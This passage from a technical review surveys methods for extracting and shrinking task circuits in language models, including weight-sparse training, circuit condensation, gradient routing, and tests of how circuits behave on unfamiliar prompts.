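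Haider and colleagues raise the related objection that a search using zero or mean ablation may find a new way to do the task among the model's weights, instead of the mechanism the model normally uses. This is a serious fault in an explanation, but in a replacement it matters only if someone has assumed that the mechanism is the same.

### Distillation with a few hundred prompts

García-Carrasco and colleagues also compared extraction with distillation. For each extracted model, they trained a new transformer with as many complete layers as would fit within the same number of weights, which was two for the smallest Greater-Than model. They trained each transformer for 20,000 passes through the data to minimise the squared difference between its logits and the full model's.

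These student models reached only about 2% accuracy on IOI and 11–13% on acronyms. On Greater-Than, the larger student reached 78% and the smaller one 93%. The smaller student's higher score is odd, but the larger one's results varied widely between runs. Since the students learned so little about the other tasks, they may have scored well on Greater-Than mainly by favouring high numbers.

The comparison shows that extraction needs very little data. García-Carrasco and colleagues acknowledge that the students failed mainly because a few hundred examples are not enough to train a model from scratch. But the prompt templates can generate many thousands more examples, and the full model can supply the target outputs for all of them. A fairer test of distillation would have trained the students on those examples, or started them from some of the full model's layers.

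### Larger models and longer answers

All these results come from one small model and three tasks with fixed-length prompts and single-token answers. García-Carrasco and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose longer answers, free text, sentiment analysis and production-size models as next steps. Several groups have since looked for circuits in larger models, but most have not replaced the full model with the circuit.

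Haider and colleagues learn masks for whole layers, heads and single neurons at the same time. In GPT-2 Small, their IOI circuit leaves out half of the MLP layers and 74% of the neurons in the MLPs' hidden layers. In Llama 3.1-8B, it leaves out 91% of the heads and 28% of the MLP layers. Removing neurons and layers would make the model much smaller, so this kind of circuit is closer to what extraction needs than an edge circuit is. However, the tests replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt, so they don't show how well the circuit would work if the rest were deleted.

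The same applies to *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which selected sets of components in Qwen3-8B. The sets averaged 86% accuracy on their own tasks and 8% on tasks from other families. Accuracy here means choosing the correct answer over one wrong alternative, so guessing would give 50%. A score of 8% suggests that the borrowed signals, which come from a different example of the task, were pushing the model towards the wrong answer. An extracted circuit would receive no such signals, so the low score is not good evidence of the loss of other abilities that supporters of narrow models hope for.

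In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. This splits the matrix into many small units, each of which reads a few numbers and writes to a few others. They rank the units by their importance for a task, keep the best, and ablate the rest by fixing them at their average activation. An engineer could delete the ablated units, since their activations are constant. In the largest model the team tested, which has 27 billion parameters, they replaced only one matrix and left the rest of the model unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, which required further training to correct the accumulated errors.

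In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) remove individual weights from larger models. They score every weight in Llama and OPT models by its relevance to a task, then set the least relevant weights to zero for as long as performance stays above a chosen level. The result doesn't depend on a second prompt, and the zeroing is permanent. But the matrices keep their original dimensions, and current hardware gains little speed from irregularly scattered zeros. A circuit of this kind could therefore lose abilities without becoming much faster.

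Choosing what to score is harder when the answer is long. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much the loss on a reasoning task rises when each head is masked, then uses these scores to decide which individual weights to remove. Ordinary pruning methods are a risky substitute for such scores. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) found that these methods delete heads that are important for a task even when they remove only a small part of the model. Their task-specific method keeps these heads, but the subnetwork it leaves is too large to count as a minimal circuit.

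*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One way to prune them is to score each part by its effect on the final answer token, which is close to what García-Carrasco and colleagues do with single-token tasks. Pruning by this score destroyed the models' accuracy on reasoning problems but hardly changed their perplexity, a standard measure of how well they predict text. The final token is presumably a poor target because the written reasoning has already determined it, so the parts that produced the reasoning appear unimportant. The study also could not separate the parts that matter for reasoning from those that matter for language in general. If that holds more widely, a circuit extracted for reasoning would have to keep much of the model's general ability.

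## Retraining a model so that its circuits become smaller

The searches described so far mostly work on a trained model without changing it. If the model spreads a task over hundreds of components, even a perfect search has to return a large circuit. Developers could instead train a new model to use fewer components for each task, or retrain an existing model to use fewer for a chosen task.

### Training with almost all weights at zero

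In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

After every update, the training procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. All weights can be nonzero at the start, and the number allowed shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of the run. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

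Removing weights after ordinary training may not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned two image-recognition transformers and found that their circuits did not become simpler. It suggests that training can organise a model's computation around sparsity, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that developed without it. This explanation is still untested.

Gao and colleagues divide their models into very small parts. A node is a single neuron, one number inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight, so the edge counts can't be compared with those of the earlier circuits, whose edges connected whole components.

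To find a circuit, the method gives each node a trainable number and keeps the node if that number is above zero. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for every node kept. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The method replaces each removed node's activation with that node's average over the model's training data.

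This form of mean ablation suits deployment better than the version in the IOI study because its averages come from Python code in general, so they don't reveal the layout of the task's prompts. Gao and colleagues explain why they avoided resample ablation using a task in which the model has to recall whether a variable started as a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so the signals borrowed from the other prompt would supply the name, and the search would miss the part of the circuit that copies it.

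The researchers tested 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and pruned each circuit to a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right answer (e^−0.15). The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well. Performance fell severely when they ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the model, so the rest did not contain adequate backups.

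### Closing a string with nine weights

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One signals that there is a quotation mark of either kind. The other identifies the kind, with a positive signal for a double mark and a negative signal for a single one.
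2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model output a double mark, and a negative value makes it output a single one.

Gao and colleagues could draw the whole circuit. However, they chose which three circuits to interpret by hand because those seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Some nodes in the string-closing circuit also respond to other things in ordinary code.

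A second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.06. After 20 tokens, a flat list has one open bracket and an average of 0.05, while a nested list has two and an average of 0.10, so only the nested list is above the threshold. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average falls to 0.05, so the model should incorrectly close it with one bracket.

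Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, a failure they call context dilution. The complete sparse model did fail on them, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The circuit also suggested that an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list could trick the model. The bracket raises the average, and the model then closes the list with two brackets.

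This is strong evidence that people can understand some circuits well enough to predict their behaviour on new inputs. Someone deploying the bracket circuit could use that understanding to limit the length of the lists or replace the circuit with a better program. Matching the full model closely would not help, because the full model has the same flaw. A critical replication has since examined how such circuits behave on unfamiliar inputs.

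The explanations are also less complete than they look in the small diagrams. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, replacing removed nodes with activations from random text hurt performance much more than replacing them with averages. On some tasks, the exact strength of a signal also matters, so explaining when a node is on or off is not enough.

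### The price of sparsity

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, so these units would spend most of their time multiplying by zero. On the H100, a common AI chip, the block-multiplying units provide about 16 times as much computing power as the units that can handle scattered weights efficiently. Gao and colleagues think that better software would help, but that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones.

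Making a model sparser without increasing its total size also makes it less capable. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a compromise by Drori, who joined a sparse core to a dense output layer and recovered more of the lost performance than fully sparse training did.

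The compute needed to run a sparse model matters less to someone who wants only one circuit from it, because a circuit with a few dozen weights would need very little. Training still takes as much compute, because the whole sparse model first has to become good at the task. In a forum post about the work, leogao (2025) writes that the method will probably never be practical for training frontier models directly, and that the main hope is to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

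### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside a fixed dense model with the same number of layers, and place a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. Besides predicting text, the training has three aims:

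- The encoders and decoders should translate the activations accurately.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over, the output should match the dense model's.
- The output should also match if the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

A fuller test would include every possible combination of switches between the models, but the number of combinations doubles with each layer, so training uses only runs with one switch.

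They describe the result as an interpretable replacement for the dense model, but their evidence is preliminary. In a bridged four-layer model, they found a node that encoded whether a quotation mark was single or double, changed its signal from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a node that helps determine whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

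These edits show that the two models represent some of the same information in corresponding places, but not that the dense model computes its answers in the same way as the sparse one, or that the sparse model could replace it in general. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those related to deception or refusal, to reduce the compute required. They would use the bridged models to study the dense model, which would remain in use.

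### Making an existing model's attention sparse

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrain an existing model instead of starting from scratch. Their aim is for each token position to receive information from as few other positions as possible. A gate opens or closes each link between two positions, and training minimises the expected number of open links while keeping the loss below a chosen limit. The penalty on open links increases when the loss is below that limit and decreases when it is above.

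GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links on average, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. Their losses rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo-7B. Circuits that recovered 90% of the logit difference needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than in the original models.

Draye and colleagues replaced the other heads' signals with zeros or averages, whichever gave the smaller circuit, so the circuits could run without a second prompt. But the researchers mostly chose a separate circuit for each prompt, and a deployed circuit has to work on all prompts. Making attention sparser also does not remove any weights, so the retrained model is no smaller until someone extracts a circuit from it.

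### Circuit Condensation

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrains a model around one chosen task. The original weights stay fixed, and a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, adjusts the model's matrices. The aim is to find the mask and the adapter that leave the fewest edges while meeting two conditions:

accuracy on the task ≥ original accuracy − 0.05

perplexity on general text ≤ 1.05 × original perplexity

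The method starts with every edge in place and repeats four steps:

1. **Rank.** It scores the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. **Prune.** It removes the lowest-scoring 30% of edges, which then carry signals from a corrupted prompt.
3. **Heal.** It trains only the adapter, for up to 500 steps, to reduce the KL divergence between the original model's output and the circuit's.
4. **Accept or restore.** It checks both conditions on separate data. The retrained model also has to pass the accuracy test with all its edges switched back on. If any check fails, the method restores the last accepted version and tries a cut half as large, down to a minimum of 5%.

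The healing step trains the adapter to match the original model's output probabilities instead of the correct answers. Training on the correct answers might teach the adapter a new way to solve the task through the remaining edges. Matching the probabilities makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours: IOI, induction, Python documentation, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject when another noun comes between them. The eight models ranged from GPT-2 Small to models with four billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, the condensed circuit had fewer edges than the one EAP-IG found in the original model at comparable accuracy. Across all runs, the condensed circuit was 8.1 times smaller by geometric mean, and 316 times smaller in the most extreme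 run.

| Task | Average reduction | Edges, GPT-2 Small | Edges, Gemma-3-4B | Edges, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.7 times | 58 | 4 | 135 |
| Induction | 18.2 times | 160 | 4 | 88 |
| Verb agreement | 5.1 times | 453 | 180 | 190 |
| Python documentation | 2.7 times | 144 | 7 | 608 |
| All edges before pruning | – | 2,041 | 10,745 | 43,993 |

Retraining accounts for most of the improvement. When Senthil Kumar ran the same loop without updating the adapter, the circuits were 7.4 times larger on average. Cutting gradually was also important. Cutting straight to the final size and then training for up to 2,000 steps gave a median accuracy of under 3% for circuits with at most 16 edges, compared with 96.5% for the full procedure.

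The loop does not necessarily find the smallest circuit. Senthil Kumar also trained the mask and the adapter together, without the gradual cuts. This method failed to find a valid circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations, but for IOI in GPT-2 Small it found one with five edges, compared with the loop's 58.

### Testing every subset

If a circuit is small enough, a computer can test every subset of its edges to see whether a smaller circuit would also do the task. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets (2¹³). Senthil Kumar ran this test on the 19 circuits, out of 96 runs, that had 13 edges or fewer. In 11 of them, no smaller subset was accurate enough. Seven others had one to three removable edges, and one 12-edge circuit needed only three of its edges. The smallest EAP-IG circuit of matching accuracy had 68 edges, far too many to test this way.

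These results are exact only for a given sample of 200 prompts, accuracy threshold and kind of ablation. No verb-agreement circuit was small enough to test this way. Even in the smallest circuits, some edges depended on each other.

A count of three or four edges also makes a circuit look simpler than it is, because it leaves out the adapter and everything that happens inside the connected heads and MLP layers. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the adapter has 2.36 million weights, about 1.9% as many as the model. The adapter cannot solve the tasks without the circuit, since accuracy was at about chance or below when every edge carried a corrupted signal. But a complete explanation of the circuit would have to include the adapter's effect on each component.

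### The weaker cases and general ability

Condensation gave a larger circuit than EAP-IG in two combinations of task and model. The circuit for Python documentation in Qwen3-0.6B had 1,877 edges with condensation and 798 with EAP-IG, and the circuit for verb agreement in GPT-2 Small had 453 and 240. Condensation's documentation circuit in GPT-2 Small had only 144 edges, but its small size is not very impressive because it was only 44% accurate at choosing among four options.

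The limit on perplexity helps to explain why the reductions were small on the documentation task. Accuracy typically stayed at 100% until a further cut would have damaged the retrained model's general ability too much.

The perplexity limit did not prevent all damage. With all edges switched on, the retrained models had a median perplexity 9% higher than the originals on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and 60–70% higher in the worst cases. Their accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5–7 percentage points. The perplexity check had used 320 other prompts, three quarters of which were Python documentation, IOI-style sentences and mathematics problems. It also did not detect some damage close to the chosen task, as three of the four model families did worse on harder IOI prompts.

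Preserving general ability makes sense if the goal is to study the model or keep using it, but it conflicts with the safety case for a narrow model. Someone who wanted only the circuit could drop the perplexity limit, which might make it smaller.

### Does the circuit still describe the original model?

Condensed circuits appear to stay close to the original models. They gave the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. The median KL divergence from the original was 0.215 across all runs and 0.056 for IOI in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.50 for an EAP-IG circuit of similar accuracy on IOI. Most of the condensed circuits' edges also mattered before retraining. In the median case, the original model's EAP-IG circuit contained all of these edges, while it would contain only 8% of a random set of the same size.

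The condensed IOI circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues described. It leaves out three of the eight backup name movers. The EAP-IG circuit contains 25 of those 26 heads, but also 36 others. Senthil Kumar therefore describes the condensed circuit as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

Another test gives reason to doubt that the mechanism stayed the same. In the account by Wang and colleagues, certain heads steer attention away from the repeated name. Senthil Kumar replaced these heads' signals with signals from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as the account predicts. The answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for the EAP-IG circuit and 64.5% for the unmodified model. The condensed circuit thus fits the human explanation better than the original model does. Differences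 in size may account for some of this, but retraining may also have removed other routes to the answer that the original model uses. If so, someone who studied only the condensed circuit would think the original model was simpler than it is.

A replacement, by contrast, can work well even if its mechanism differs from the original model's. But its developers would have to test it as a new model, because safety tests of the original would not necessarily apply.

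Condensed circuits cannot yet replace the model, because they still run with signals from a corrupted prompt. Those signals also help explain how four edges can be enough for induction. The original prompt repeats a pair of words, such as "A B", and ends with "A". The corrupted prompt has "C" wherever the original has "B", so its signals still carry the repeated pattern, and the circuit only has to change the answer from "C" to "B".

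Senthil Kumar tried some documentation circuits with averages instead. Accuracy fell to zero in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but was still 92% in Llama-3.2-1B. EAP-IG circuits were similarly sensitive when they left out a comparable share of the edges. An obvious next step would be to use averages or zeros throughout the loop, so that the adapter learns to work without a second prompt. The sparse models of Gao and colleagues are closer to this goal, since their circuits already run on constants, but they take far more compute to train. Condensation took a median of about three hours on a single GPU.

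### Gradient routing

Developers can also decide during training where a model will store a particular ability. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking some of the updates that a piece of training text would normally cause. If text about viruses can update only certain neurons, knowledge of viruses should collect there, and the developers can delete those neurons later. Circuit extraction does the opposite, keeping one chosen ability and deleting everything else.

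In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers. Deleting those neurons at first hurt performance slightly more on general text than on biology text related to weapons risks. Brief retraining on general text repaired most of the damage there. Even after further training on two of the biology examples, the loss on biology text remained 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 on general text.

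The method can also work when developers label only some of the relevant text. In experiments with a much smaller model trained on children's stories, it removed knowledge of a topic better than leaving out the labelled stories did, though performance on other stories got worse. Cloud and colleagues suggest that once the chosen neurons have learned something useful, they also help with similar unlabelled text, so the rest of the model has less need to learn it. They call this absorption.

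Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled the idea up to five billion parameters. They add a small module to each MLP layer for every sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text on a subject always updates its module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. The output of each layer is

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

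where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 for a user who may have that ability and 0 for one who may not. A single training run can therefore produce models with different sets of abilities.

With a module switched off, the model performed about as well on that module's subject as a model that had never seen the relevant text. Restoring the ability through further training was also about as hard as teaching it to that other model, and much harder than restoring it in models whose developers had tried to remove it after training. Roland and colleagues tested this with about half a million tokens of text on the subject, and they expect someone with much more data or computing power to recover part of the ability.

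These methods normally must start before the model learns the ability. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the approach to existing mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses a few MLP "experts" for each token. The method trains designated experts on hazardous text, and trains the original experts on general text with the designated experts switched off. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts is supposed to decay because nothing reinforces it.

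A model with its virology module deleted keeps every ability that nobody thought to route, unlike a circuit extracted for one task. Gradient routing is therefore much more useful to developers who want a general model without a few known dangers than to those who want a model that can do only one thing.

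## How circuits behave on inputs they were not found on

Two circuits can agree on every prompt used to find them and disagree on others. The clearest example comes from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a LessWrong post by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The post repeats the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, who trained models with almost all their weights at zero, and then examines whether the resulting circuits work the same way as the models they came from.

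The replication tested two-layer models trained on simple stories on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of IOI, and deciding whether a sentence ends with a question mark or a full stop. The main result mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on the pronoun and IOI tasks, and two of the three did on the punctuation task.

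### Two rules that fit the same prompts

In the simplified IOI task, the model reads "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and should continue with "him", the pronoun for the first name. The circuit search used only prompts in which the two names differ in gender. On those prompts, a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules conflict when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, peter urged", the correct rule gives "him" and the other gives "her".

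The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, counting only "him" and "her". It must therefore mostly follow the correct rule, since the other rule would have given the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. These circuits performed about as well as the full model on the prompts used to find them. But on same-gender prompts, many of them gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, while others found with the same model, task and settings did not.

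Adding same-gender prompts to the search would probably fix this case, but someone first has to notice that the original prompts fit two different rules. This is easy to notice with two names and two pronouns, but much harder with the prompts of a real product.

### Why choosing parts is a form of training

The researcher also searched for a circuit that performs a task the model had never learned. The task was a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the correct next word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A circuit of about 30 nodes gave the correct word a probability of over 95%. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. A circuit's size is therefore some evidence of whether the model already had the ability, but a small circuit with a high score doesn't prove that it did.

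Some circuits also reached the right answer by a different mechanism from the full model's. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the name. In a circuit for the pronoun task, the same head attends equally to all the words, because the search removed every node that would control where it attends. The circuit still works because its remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the head's average over the words contains little except the name.

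Individual nodes can also play different roles in the circuit and the full model. One node in an IOI circuit has a negative signal for female names, but in the full model it has a positive signal for male names. A node in a punctuation circuit identifies questions, but in the full model its signal at the end of a sentence does not depend on whether the sentence is a question. Labels based on what these nodes do in the circuit would be wrong for the full model.

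These results make more sense if we think of the search as a kind of training. Like ordinary training, it adjusts numbers to reduce the loss on examples, but these numbers determine which parts of the network stay rather than how strongly they connect. The search can choose among a very large number of circuits. There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, and the models in the replication had more than 1,000 nodes.

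Selecting part of a network can create an ability that the full network lacks, as experiments on untrained networks show. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes earlier work that found parts of a random network with 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories, without changing any weights. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) did the same for translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*. With a trained table of word encodings, the part they selected from a random transformer reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark.

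More recent work uses masks openly as something to train. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, look for parts of a language model whose removal corrects its mistakes. They freeze the weights, let the masked model write several answers to each question, reward the better answers, and update only the mask. This is ordinary reinforcement learning applied to a mask. (They later retrain the weights of the parts they find.)

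*Break It Down* (2023) includes a useful control, which is to run the same search on a model with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, success on the trained model is weak evidence about what that model learned. Another safeguard is to train the mask to match the full model's output instead of a list of correct answers. This would have prevented the nonsense circuit, because the full model does not give that circuit's answers. It might not have prevented the wrong pronoun rule, because both rules produce the same pronouns on opposite-gender prompts.

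### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

Layer normalisation, which contributes to self-repair when researchers ablate a single head, can have a much stronger effect when they remove nearly the whole network. The last normalisation, just before the model scores the possible next words, divides the residual stream by its size. A pruned circuit has a smaller residual stream, so this division enlarges the remaining signals.

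Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 1 to the signal for the right answer, and the stream has a size of 20. Dividing the signal by the stream's size gives 10/20 = 0.5. A circuit that keeps two of these nodes has a signal of only 2, but if its stream has shrunk to a size of 3, the result is 2/3, or about 0.67. The circuit then favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, even though its signal before division is a fifth as large.

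To prevent this, the researcher recorded the full model's divisors on each batch of prompts and used them in the circuit. In the example, the signal would then be 2/20 = 0.1, and the circuit would need more nodes. Circuits did become much larger for a given loss, but the effect on same-gender prompts was mixed. Freezing the divisors improved performance in the model with a width of 3,072 and worsened it in the one with a width of 1,024. The researcher found this surprising and suggested that the settings chosen for each model, which were the same for all 100 runs, may have happened to work well in one case and badly in the other.

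The amplification makes a circuit misleading as an explanation, because the two nodes seem to do a job that actually takes ten. In an extracted circuit, the amplification is part of how the new model works, but it makes the circuit depend on fewer signals and enlarges any error in them. Freezing the divisors in deployment would be awkward because they change with the input and computing them requires the full model.

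### The pruning method and a proposed remedy

The replication attributes its results to the pruning method and concludes that they reveal little about whether training sparse models is a good idea. It replaced removed nodes with zeros, because zeros usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used the nodes' average activations. This choice may have made matters worse. In hindsight, the replication suggests, averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. We therefore don't know how often the original procedure produces circuits that follow the wrong rule.

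A commenter on the post proposed a stricter search. Removing all the nodes outside the circuit at once can hide their importance because their effects may cancel. If one outside node raises the right answer's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, and both appear irrelevant. The proposed search still chooses which nodes to keep, but it removes only some of the others, selected either at random or by an adversary that tries to maximize the loss. The circuit has to work whichever subset is missing. The adversary must choose one subset for a whole batch, so that it can't exploit random noise in particular prompts.

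The commenter's group uses this approach when it splits a model's weights into simpler pieces, but the comment reports no results for weight-sparse circuits. The approach should expose nodes that change their role when the rest of the model is missing. It may help less with the two pronoun rules, because leaving parts of the correct mechanism running doesn't necessarily increase the loss on prompts where the rules agree. An extracted circuit also never runs with half of the other parts present, so it could work without passing this test. The test would be valuable for deployment if it led to circuits that handle new inputs as the full model does, but this has yet to be shown.

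### Longer and reworded IOI prompts

The replication's models were tiny, but researchers have also tested circuits from larger models on unfamiliar prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried the published 26-head IOI circuit on prompts that should defeat it. Just before "John gave a drink to", they added a remark such as "Mary was happy". Both names now occur twice, so a procedure that drops the repeated name has nothing left to output. A longer version mentions Mary three times. They used 200 prompts of each kind:

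| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did better than the full model and was almost always right. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which leaves the circuit's duplicate-detecting heads active only at the second "John" and replaces their signals at all other positions with averages. The circuit therefore never detects that "Mary" is repeated too. When the researchers restored the missing connections from the repeated "Mary", the circuit's logit differences fell to 1.62 and 0.97, below the full model's.

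This success would probably not carry over to an extracted circuit. A head that stays in the model runs at every position, so it would also detect the repeated "Mary" unless engineers add a rule that finds the second "John" in each sentence. But the same 26 heads were enough for all three kinds of prompts, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to extract whole heads.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* covers more kinds of rewording in three models. The table below shows how faithful a circuit found on ordinary IOI prompts is on each variant. The circuit contains the top 5% of edges. The figures in brackets are for a circuit of the same size found on the variant itself.

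| Test prompts | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 73% | 90% | 93% |
| Passive ("John was given a drink by") | 55% (52%) | 90% (88%) | 102% (106%) |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 61% (56%) | 83% (98%) | 85% (84%) |
| Labels ("Person X", "Person Y") | 56% (83%) | 78% (92%) | 76% (84%) |
| Three people | 42% (56%) | 57% (98%) | 63% (77%) |

The ordinary circuit performs about as well as a dedicated circuit on passive prompts, but clearly worse on prompts with labels or a third person. The full Llama model correctly answered all 500 three-person prompts in an accuracy test, so the circuit's low faithfulness on three-person prompts is not due to the full model failing at the task.

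On other tasks, the loss ranges from almost none to severe. Llama circuits for three ways of asking for a sum scored 96–103% on each other's prompts. But when Qwen had to recall which of eight objects was in a given box, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored only 27% on questions about the last, compared with 93% for a circuit found on questions about the last.

Circuits with different edges can behave similarly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different edges in the circuits for copying common and rare tokens, but edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with the others. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that rate text, found that rewording the instruction changed a circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of prompts. Rewording the instruction and also renaming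 the prompt's fields changed the circuit more.

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since nobody can list every possible sentence template. In GPT-2 Small, the templates for a verb-agreement task fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. They also tested whether weight-sparse training pushes a model to use one circuit for every wording, and found no strong evidence that it does.

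Developers can make a circuit more likely to work on new inputs by choosing components that matter under many conditions. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image recognition by leaving out components whose importance depends on the exact dataset. The resulting circuits were more stable and generally performed better on unusual images. However, the method does not show what a particular circuit will do with a new input.

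### Why a circuit needs its own safety tests

Even on familiar kinds of prompts, a circuit makes different mistakes from the full model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the published IOI circuit on 26,000 prompts, counting only the two names as possible answers. GPT-2 Small got 225 wrong. The circuit repeated 14% of these errors and disagreed with the model on 0.66% of the prompts that the model got right. It therefore made about 202 errors, of which about 170 were new. The circuit was slightly more accurate overall, but a list of the full model's failures would have missed more than four fifths of the circuit's failures.

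Zhang and colleagues made the circuit more like the model by restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and position, but this more than doubled its errors, to about 445. The larger circuit repeated 75% of the model's errors and also disagreed with the model on more of the prompts that the model got right.

Some of the model's errors depended on the object in the sentence. For 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, replacing the information about the object with that from the word "snack" restored the right name. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had also found that the object matters, in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. When they searched for prompts on which the IOI circuit's output was furthest from the model's, the worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

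An extracted circuit is therefore a new model, and safety tests of the full model are not evidence about it. Those tests measured what all the components did together, but the circuit replaces most of them with constants and may use the rest differently. In the pronoun experiment, the full model would have passed a test on same-gender prompts that many of its circuits would have failed. Test results for one circuit do not carry over to another either, because the 77 circuits all met the same standard and still behaved differently.

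The tests should also use the exact version that will run, with the weights outside the circuit deleted and the constants in place, not a masked model. Developers can still use the full model as a reference by running it and the circuit on new prompts and examining every disagreement.

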